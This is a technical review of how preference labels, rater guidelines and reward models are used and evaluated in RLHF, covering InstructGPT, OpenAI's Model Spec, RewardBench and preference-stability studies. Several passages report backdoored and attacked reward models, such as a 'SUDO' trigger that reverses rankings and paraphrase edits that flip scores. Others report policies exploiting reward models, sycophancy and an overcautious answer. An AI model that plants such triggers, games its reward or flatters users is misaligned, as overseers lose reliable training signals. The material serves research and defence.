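The 2019 instructions had no rule for choosing between an accurate summary that left out the main point and a complete one that got a name wrong. Ouyang and colleagues wrote a rule for such trade-offs in their final evaluations. For most tasks, contractors were to rate the more truthful and harmless output higher, even if it was less helpful. They were to prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

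Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain. One answer gives a full method that works but misstates when people first used it, and the other correctly advises a visit to the dry cleaner. The full method is rated higher because it meets all three conditions: it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less accurate, and the stakes are low. If the question is how much of a medicine to give a child, and the more helpful answer contains an equally small error, the correct but less helpful answer is rated higher because the stakes are high. For borderline cases, contractors had to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Nobody defined "much more" or "slightly less", so two careful people could follow the rule and still choose differently.

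OpenAI now publishes a much longer document, the Model Spec, on how it wants its models to behave. It is not a manual for raters, but it also defines what counts as a better answer. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* explains that the company handles conflicts between its objectives mainly through a chain of command, in which OpenAI's instructions come before the developer's, and the developer's before the user's. Developers and users can change most of the defaults within limits that OpenAI sets. The choice between answers therefore depends partly on who asked for something, whereas under the InstructGPT rule it depended only on how much better an answer was and what was at stake.

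The difference affects how a rater should judge a one-sided answer. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the edition of 29 October 2026 lets a user explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the user wants to hear. A user who requests the best case against a sugar tax can have it, but one who only complains about the tax should still get an objective answer. A rater therefore needs to see the exact request to tell whether a one-sided or an objective answer is better.

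Any such document leaves some ambiguity. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* tells readers to turn to the preamble when it is unclear how a rule applies. But the company's aims can conflict. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. A user correcting a recipe has no reason to consider OpenAI's reputation, so a rater who followed these aims could reject an answer the user would have liked.

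Examples can make a rule clearer if they are hard enough. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the October 2026 edition, thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The same could happen with example comparisons for raters. If one summary is more accurate, more complete and better written than the other, the comparison doesn't show raters how to weigh these qualities against each other.

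### What the guidelines left out

The 2019 instructions did not rule out copying, but copying at least kept most of the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For a model trained only on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. Raters may have rewarded copying simply because it was accurate.

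Accuracy doesn't fully explain the raters' preferences, though. When they compared summaries written by people with just the first three sentences of the source, they preferred the three sentences 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The researchers concluded that the raters had not been judging quality as intended. Checking whether a summary copies the source is quick, so raters who mainly did that could work faster. The evaluation used the same pool of raters and the same instructions as the training, so a high win rate could not reveal that the instructions lacked a rule.

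Adding "penalise copying" to the guidelines might not have fixed this. One policy started from the model trained on human-written summaries and then went through the same reinforcement learning. It copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, compared with 71% and 98% for the original policies. But only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. A better guideline would also have had to state how much accuracy to give up for original wording, and the researchers could hardly have known they needed such a rule before they saw what the policies did.

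A guideline can also contain the right rule without changing how the model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told their evaluators that an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise. Yet InstructGPT offered several explanations when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises. The reward model never receives the guideline, only the choices people made while following it, so it can't learn a rule that the prompts never called on them to apply.

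Models sometimes overapply a guideline given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what one doesn't know. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers attributed this answer partly to their instruction. A contractor's preference for the more cautious of two answers doesn't show how much caution would have been enough, whereas a user who receives the pumpkin answer can ask for a more direct one.

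### How often raters agree

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of comparisons in which people picked the best of four outputs. Several contractors and two of the researchers judged each comparison.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations of a story | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two contractors | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a contractor | 44% | 38% |
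| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and contractors, but the more detailed appendix table, the source of the figures above, lists them as the agreement between two contractors. The main text's figures probably come from the wrong row of that table.

If the appendix is right, the figures can help distinguish carelessness from a real difference in standards. Suppose contractors shared the researchers' standards but sometimes chose at random. Their 46% agreement with each other on the Reddit summaries would then imply that they chose at random about 24% of the time and agreed with a researcher about 52% of the time. Their measured agreement with researchers is 38%, with a margin of 5 points. For cheerful text, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the measured 44%.

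The raters of cheerful text may simply have been inconsistent, while the raters of summaries seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not. This fits what the researchers suspected about copying. Collecting several votes on each comparison would have made the labels for cheerful text more reliable, but for summaries it would mainly have recorded the wrong standard more precisely.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two outputs. A second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening contractors for agreement with the researchers evidently did not guarantee that they would agree with each other.

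Disagreement also limits how well any reward model can appear to do. Suppose each rater independently matches the majority view with probability p, and every pair is equally hard. Two raters agree when both match it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p ≈ 0.84, so a reward model that predicted the majority view perfectly would match a single rater's label only about 84% of the time.

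In practice the limit may be lower, because some pairs are harder than others. If everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and the other 54% were toss-ups, two raters would again agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but a perfect predictor of the majority would now match a single rater only 73% of the time. Real data should lie between the two cases. A reward model that matches 72% of individual labels, as InstructGPT's did for the contractors whose labels it was trained on, could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

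If the 84% figure is right, about one label in six goes against the majority view. A vote of three raters would match that view 93% of the time, and a vote of five 97%. But Ouyang and colleagues used only one contractor to label most comparisons because of the cost. Extra votes would also have shown them where contractors were split. They doubted that training on the average preference was desirable in those cases, since a minority group's judgement may deserve more weight when the text is about that group.

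### What raters bring to the choice

Raters may disagree partly because their beliefs and backgrounds differ. In a voluntary survey that 19 of the InstructGPT contractors answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a contractor's beliefs and background may affect some judgements. They also warn that their models follow the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not those of people in general.

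Raters also have to guess what someone else wanted. Contractors marked about 8% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous, and could skip a request if it was very unclear or they lacked the expertise to judge it. Skipping keeps some bad guesses out of the data, but the reward model must still score answers to such requests. The researchers at first asked contractors whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

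OpenAI's current raters get more context. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. They write a summary of what they believe the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. Sometimes they also see an overview of what the user has used the chatbot for before. A reviewer can use the summary to spot a misreading, which isn't possible with a preference label alone, but nobody asks the user what they meant.

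Raters may also reward answers they shouldn't. Someone who can't check a claim must judge it by how convincing the answer sounds, and an answer that contradicts the user can seem less helpful. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, 80% of raters don't know it is wrong, and 70% of those prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 56% of comparisons, even if everyone who knows the belief is wrong rejects it. A reward model trained on these labels gives the agreeing answer the higher score.

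This tendency is known as sycophancy, and GPT-4o had become notorious for it. The documents that Cox saw show OpenAI using contractors to train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. But one of the guides also asks for replies that are "appropriately warm", so each contractor has to decide where warmth becomes flattery. A well-informed stranger with a clear guideline may give a more useful label than a live user who holds the mistaken belief, because that user has more reason than anyone to like an answer that confirms it.

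### What happens to labels when the guideline changes

Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was what the researchers "really care about". The researchers had put helpfulness first in training because a model that sometimes refuses requests raises design questions that they wanted to leave for later.

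A fuller answer about a child's medicine could win under the training rule despite a small error, but it should lose under the evaluation rule. The stored pair still records it as the winner and doesn't show which rule the contractor was following. The yes-or-no questions might help find such cases, but they also changed during the project, so the records are incomplete.

Adding new labels offsets the old ones only slowly. Suppose 30,000 stored labels favour the more helpful answer in conflicts like this, and 5,000 new ones favour the more truthful answer. A reward model trained on both sets without information about the change will prefer the helpful answer at odds of 6 to 1, a lead of 1.79 points (log 6). The ranking reverses only when the new labels outnumber the old. Developers can delete the old labels instead, but they then also lose all the comparisons on which the two rules agree.

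The old and new priorities probably agree in many cases, because the old labels still worked fairly well under the new priorities. In the final evaluations, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The old labels worked less well where the priorities conflict. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed the user's instruction even if it could lead to harm.

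Guidelines now change often. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and again on 29 October, when it removed most of the detailed guidance on style, Infobae reports. The company argued that a model's style should suit each user, based on that user's own comments and context. Weeks earlier, contractors had been steering ChatGPT towards fewer emojis and more restrained language, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. If OpenAI keeps using the contractors' ratings, it will apply one style to everyone after deciding that styles should differ. thezvi adds that some of the guidance OpenAI cut back as style, such as sections on curiosity and on loving humanity, concerned more than style.

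A rubric that an AI judge applies is much easier to update than a set of human rankings, because the developer can keep the outputs, rewrite the criteria and have the judge mark everything again. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt took five minutes, contractors would need nearly 2,800 hours to rank the outputs again, while an AI judge would need only computing time.

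However, turning a guideline into a rubric can lose part of its meaning. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points to an answer with no false statements and 2 points to one that solves the user's problem. For the wine stain, the full method with its trivial slip earns 2 points and the referral to the dry cleaner earns 3, although the InstructGPT rule favours the full method. If the developer raises the weight for solving the problem to 4, the rubric ranks the stain answers correctly but not the medicine answers. No fixed pair of weights works for both questions, because the rule depends on the stakes and the size of the error, and a yes-or-no item records neither. The developer could write separate criteria for each request, or have a model write them, but someone would then have to check those criteria too.

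Developers also try to teach models the guideline itself, as Anthropic does with the written principles of Constitutional AI. OpenAI is exploring ways to train its models to internalise the Model Spec but admits that its current models don't fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model that followed the Model Spec perfectly would still repeat any mistake in it.

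To find such mistakes, developers have to ask people about the rules as well as the outputs. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. The survey included far more people than the 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. But broad agreement in a survey can still hide a serious objection from a minority, such as the students who needed the grant.

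### Contractors who leave the judgement to AI

Some of the labels that developers buy as human judgements come from AI. In September 2026, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do this work. One contractor admitted having used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Another claimed that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Cox interviewed only a few contractors, all anonymously, so their accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

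Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. This does limited damage if few raters do it. Suppose 84% of honest raters prefer the same output in a pair. If 10% of all raters choose at random, the share of all raters choosing that output falls to 81%, and if 10% always choose the opposite of what they think, it falls to 77%. The reward model learns a smaller difference between the two outputs but still ranks them correctly.

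Raters who consult the same chatbot are a greater danger, because their errors all favor the same outputs. Suppose honest raters choose output B over output A 60% of the time, but 30% of all raters use a chatbot that always picks A. A then wins 58% of the comparisons, and the reward model wrongly learns to score A above B.

Checking how often raters agree would not expose those who use the chatbot. In this example, they agree with a randomly chosen colleague 58% of the time and honest raters only 48%, so a company that removed the raters who disagreed most would remove honest ones. The reviewers who check contractors' work therefore look for other signs, such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. The document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Reviewers can check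 wording only when a rater writes a critique, not when the rater just chooses between two outputs.

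## Tests of how accurately reward models predict human judgement

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled pairs that they kept out of its training. It scores both outputs in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the output the person preferred gets the higher score. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write this as

Acc = (1/n) Σ 1[r(x, w) > r(x, l)]

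where w is again the preferred output, l is the other one, and the bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of five.

Reward models have predicted real human labels only modestly well. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public set of preference pairs about helpful and harmless replies. None reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers also supplied each reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. The text already contained all of this information, so the models had evidently missed some fairly simple patterns in what raters chose.

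### How the benchmarks choose their pairs

Developers compare reward models on shared test sets called benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the usual format, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, and covered chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version in which a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives only 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version, partly because the good answer had to beat three bad ones instead of one. If a model scores the good answer above each bad one 90% of the time, independently, it scores it above all three only 73% of the time.

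Few of these labels record what a person preferred. For factual questions, the researchers collected ordinary answers and others with deliberate subtle errors, and kept only those whose accuracy two language models agreed on. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked the answers. For maths, the researchers took a majority vote among answers and then verified every item by hand. A section called Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle changes in content and ignores differences in style, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

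*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. On this website, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Because voters judge answers to their own prompts, their votes are closer to live feedback than a contractor's guess about what a stranger wanted. A second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that programs have marked as right or wrong.

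Reward models now score much higher on tests with checked answers than on tests of human votes. In June 2025 the best model on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, though only 66.3% on precise instructions. *R-Align* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, an open language model used as a judge, scored 87.9% on RewardBench 2 but only 65.2% on PPE's human votes. It describes both tests as pairwise, so the 87.9% may come from an easier format than picking one answer from four. The best trained reward model in the 2024 study had already matched 66.6% of the votes. Disagreement between people probably lowers the scores on votes, but nobody knows by how much.

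A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee agreement with a particular group of raters either. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested the same Skywork model on 2,312 of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs about harmlessness. The model ranked 61.9% of the pairs correctly. An older reward model that scored less than half as high on RewardBench 2 ranked 73.9% correctly, perhaps because its training data were more like these pairs.

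Test procedures also differ. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties section, uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop instructions for AI judges, and averages three runs on the rest. Its scores therefore shouldn't be ranked with the original ones.

A reward model's errors on individual votes can average out when it ranks chatbots. In PPE, Athene-RM-70B matched 66.6% of votes, so it was wrong about a single user's choice between two answers about one time in three. It still ranked the 20 chatbots in the data in almost the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical rankings). A developer could therefore use it with some confidence to judge which of two chatbots people like better.

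### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by using them to train language models that people then judged. Each reward model scored the same 128,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the researchers used the reward model's highest-scoring answer as the chosen answer and one at a random position in its ranking as the rejected answer. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

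The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the site's chess-style rating scale, against 1178 for the original model. With that gap, the copy would be expected to beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, produced copies that scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these results better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its worst categories of prompt instead of its average. They suspect that training exploits any weak area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had picked popular models with high RewardBench scores, and differences within such a narrow range may mean little. With only nine models,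 the true correlation for accuracy on human votes could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95. The votes used to measure accuracy also came from the same website as those used to judge the trained copies, which favours this measure over the others.

Malik and colleagues used automatic tests instead of voters, and found that how well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how developers use the reward model. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The link was weak in reinforcement learning, where the researchers trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Among reward models from the same family as the policy, one that scored 50 on the benchmark did about as well as one that scored 68. Several of the highest-scoring reward models came from another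 family, and training with them often brought no improvement.

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* compares two AI judges with similar scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as sources of reward for the same policy. The reward rose steadily under both, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise finds that a better RewardBench score doesn't necessarily give a better policy. It also finds that a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised scores mainly by making answers longer, whereas one with 72 billion kept their length stable.

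*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark built around individual users' preferences, claims to correlate much more strongly with the quality of trained policies than other benchmarks do. If this holds up, the other benchmarks' weaker correlation is partly due to their choice of test pairs, and better pairs could improve it.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and people rank them A, B, C from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which matches the human ranking. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which reverses B and C, so it orders only two of the three pairs correctly.

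In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Answer A, the best answer, exceeds the average by 0.01 under the accurate reward model and by 0.5 under the less accurate one, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards A fifty times as hard. The KL penalty worsens the problem because it resists every change equally. With β at 0.1, the accurate model's scores would raise the odds of A over B by only about 11%, however long training lasted.

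Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to outputs sampled from the policy. It therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy. They prove that as this variance falls, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. This lower bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, and cutting the variance to a thousandth raises it tenfold.

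Their experiments used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement, so that they knew the true score of every output. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's outputs and stored outputs from a public dataset. They also compressed the true scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale so that no model gained an advantage from larger numbers alone.

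| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

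The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the squeezed scores than on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, some reward models even worked better than the true scores. After the first pass, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because of the deliberately squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that this correlation can be positive for other sets of reward models.

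Accuracy still matters in longer runs. A policy trained with an inaccurate reward model stopped improving sooner and could get worse. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several starting policies. Training with the least accurate one, which had the highest variance, produced the largest increase in the reward model's own scores but no matching gain in true quality. The best reward model varied from one starting policy to another.

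The table also shows that an ordinary benchmark can lead developers to pick the wrong reward model. Of the three trained reward models, the one trained only on stored outputs is the most accurate on other stored outputs and the least accurate on the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that policies learned poorly from reward models of this kind and tended to exploit them. When developers use a reward model to choose the best of several answers, the variance of the scores doesn't matter, because only their order affects the choice. This may explain why Malik and colleagues found such different correlations for training and for choosing among answers.

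Some reward model errors may even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy drawn towards mediocre answers. Suppose it gives a mediocre answer (worth 0.6) 60% of the time, an excellent one (worth 1) 1% of the time, and worthless ones otherwise. The average value is 0.37. The push towards each answer is its probability times the difference between its value and that average, which is 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.138 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.63 = 0.0063 for the excellent one. The policy can therefore get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the excellent answer is the only one that training makes more likely.

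Under their theory, errors on very rare outputs are also harmless. This is compatible with the example of a fault in 1% of outputs that training makes common, because the theorem covers only a limited training time and requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. Shang and colleagues used these ideas to weight ranking errors by the harm they do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than unweighted accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

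### Edits that reverse a score

A person who prefers one answer to another should still prefer it after someone has swapped a few words for synonyms. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines a failure to do this. Let h be the value that people place on an output, and let x′, w′ and l′ be edited versions of the prompt and the two answers. The edit keeps people's order:

h(x, w) > h(x, l) and h(x′, w′) > h(x′, l′)

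The reward model is unstable on this pair if some such edit reverses its own order:

r(x, w) > r(x, l) but r(x′, w′) < r(x′, l′)

The researchers edited only pairs of answers that the reward model had ranked correctly. The first kind of edit was a paraphrase. They calculated which five words in each answer most affected the model's score, then had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, repeating this until the ranking flipped or they had made 15 attempts. The second kind added a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the worse one, in up to five combinations. The results on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs were as follows.

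| Reward model | Accuracy before editing | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The first model ranked only about 37% of all pairs correctly at the start and kept that ranking throughout the paraphrasing search. These are worst-case figures, since the search stopped as soon as it succeeded, and random rewording would flip far fewer pairs. They matter because reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring wordings, though by a different method.

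It is less certain that the edits leave people's preferences unchanged. In one published example, a reply to someone who drinks to feel better began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down". The paraphrase opened with "Wow" and called alcohol the person's "go-to", which a rater might well find flippant. An added warning that an answer may be misleading is also a reason to trust it less, so a sensible reader might make some of the same flips shown in the last column.

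Poisoned-Reward-7B, the most accurate of the four on these pairs, has a fault that no test on ordinary held-out pairs would reveal. Its makers corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its ranking. Adding the word reversed the ranking on 92.5% of the pairs the model had ranked correctly.

The remedy works on the reward model's internal activity. Edited pairs activate unusual features in a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express that activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For paraphrases aimed at the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier distinguished edited from unedited pairs 94.6% of the time using these features, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. One method then suppresses the 200 most suspicious features, while the other learns a correction from all the features and adds it to the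 score.

On the same model, the learned correction restored 81.3% of the rankings that added phrases had flipped, and kept 96.1% of the unedited rankings right. It restored 68.7% when the phrases were ones it had not been trained on, but only 20.5% when the flips came from paraphrases. Suppressing features restored 29.5% of the paraphrase flips but made about one in seven unedited rankings wrong. The learned correction is useful against tricks that developers know about, but it leaves most paraphrase flips in place, and no filter for suspicious phrases would catch them.

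### Trained reward models and AI judges

An AI judge needs no preference data of its own, because a developer can state the standard in the prompt. In the 2024 tests, judges agreed with people about as often as the best trained reward models did. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of PPE's human votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 67.3%, compared with 66.6% for the reward model Athene-RM-70B. Combining several judges raised agreement only to 68.6%. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored higher than the leading reward model at maths (89.8% against 77.6%) but lower at spotting answers that strayed from the question (80.5% against 98.4%).

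Those judges are now old, and newer ones are probably better at checking facts and calculations. It's less clear that they're better at predicting people's tastes, given Qwen3-14B's 65.2%.

The computation required depends on how many answers need a score. A trained reward model scores each answer in one reading, so 32 answers take 32 readings. A judge that compares answers two at a time needs 31 comparisons to find a winner by knockout and 496 to compare every pair, and it often writes out its reasoning each time. Frick and colleagues gave judges only five pairs per prompt because the judges could not easily handle all 32 answers. Judges can also rate answers one at a time. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and reported whichever worked better for each model.

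A language model judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct maths answer 86% of the time with one standard prompt and only 63% with another. A trained reward model doesn't use such a prompt, although its training data can cause similar errors.

Judges may favour whichever answer they read first, so researchers shuffle the order, which turns this bias into random error. If a judge picked the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of cases and was right in 80% of the others, its accuracy would be 71%, but neither answer would benefit overall. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for a certain kind of writing. Language models recognise and favour their own text, according to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that Malik and colleagues cite, and a policy can learn to write like its judge. Judges and reward models may also favour long answers.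 For comparison, Frick and colleagues included a naive model that chose by length alone, and it picked the working program over the faulty one 31% of the time.

Benchmarks may hide such biases if AI judges also supplied the labels, as they did for the factual questions in RewardBench 2. A judge that shares the labellers' blind spots will then look accurate. Frick and colleagues avoided AI judges as a source of labels for this reason. (Judges have a separate weakness in conversations, where they can miss genuine corrections.)

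### Fixed answers and a single verdict

All these tests compare a score with a person's one-time judgement of fixed answers. Suppose a Chatbot Arena user votes for the creamier of two pasta recipes and then remembers that a guest is vegan. The vote still counts, and a reward model that predicts it is scored as correct. The user also couldn't ask for a third recipe, so the test can't show whether the reward model would have recognised a better one.

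The selection of pairs removes other cases where a person would have had more to say. Frick and colleagues excluded tied votes from their accuracy figures and dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. These exclusions make the measurement cleaner, but a live user could have explained a tie.

New votes would reveal a change in public taste, and Frick and colleagues designed their benchmark so that others could repeat the vote collection. A test could also mention the vegan guest in the prompt and check whether the reward model then gives a lower score to a response that uses cream. As with a rubric, this requires someone to think of the guest beforehand.

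## Training experiments that compare fresh labels with stored ones

To study what happens when a policy keeps changing but its reward model doesn't, researchers have trained some policies with labels collected throughout the run and others with labels all collected at the start. Tests on fixed pairs can't measure this effect. The experiments with human raters date from 2019 to 2022 and used models far weaker than today's. Most later work uses a model instead of human raters.

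### When the labels stop at the start

In a 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them all at the beginning, the agents did badly. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The researchers' explanation was that training changes how often an agent gets into each situation, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour learns only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, a player acting at random misses the ball constantly and almost never wins a point. Suppose 10% of its clips show a lost point and 0.2% show a won one. In 5,000 comparisons of two clips each, 1,000 clips would show a loss but only 20 would show a win. A reward model could learn from these that losing a point is bad but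 learn very little about winning one. An agent that returned every ball would then earn nearly all the reward this model can give.

Fresh comparisons could correct this, but only if the agent sometimes won a point and a person saw it, because more labels on endless rallies would give the reward model no information about scoring.

In this test, a program labelled the clips by comparing their true game scores. The labels had none of the errors that come from human fatigue or inconsistency, so the failure came from the choice of clips. The test therefore shows the value of labelling new behaviour, whether a person or a program supplies the labels.

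In the standard version, most labels still came early. For the simulated robots, the researchers collected a quarter of the comparisons before training and then let the rate of labelling fall in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames the agent had experienced. The rate halved after 2 million frames and fell to a tenth of its initial value after 18 million. For the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight.

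Real contractors didn't keep to such a schedule. On most of the games, their labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggested that uneven working hours were part of the reason, because a burst of labelling covers only what the agent is doing at the time. A simulated hopping robot improved irregularly because one contractor didn't follow the schedule. Experiments that use a program to label immediately avoid this problem, so they make fresh labels look easier to use than they are.

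### Fresh and stored labels from people

Ziegler and colleagues ran the comparison with human labels on four writing tasks in 2019. In the runs with fresh labels, the number of labels required before the policy's nth episode was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the total. Training paused whenever the raters fell behind. Halfway through the run, the raters had to have supplied 75% of the labels due after the start.

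The nineteen retrainings of the reward model were evenly spaced by number of labels, so they became less frequent as the run went on. If one came after each additional 5% of the later labels, the first fell after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy would then have trained against a fixed reward model for the last 22% of its run. Each retraining also started from the original language model and used every label collected so far, so labels on outdated outputs continued to affect the reward model.

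For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on each summarising task with 60,000 labels, all on the starting model's outputs. Three raters then voted between the two policies' summaries of each of 1,024 texts. The other rows below compare policies trained with different numbers of fresh labels.

| Policies compared | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 fresh labels against 60,000 stored | 64% to 36% | 65% to 35% |
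| 60,000 fresh labels against 30,000 fresh | 40% to 60% | 62% to 38% |
| 60,000 fresh labels against 15,000 fresh | 79% to 21% | 47% to 53% |

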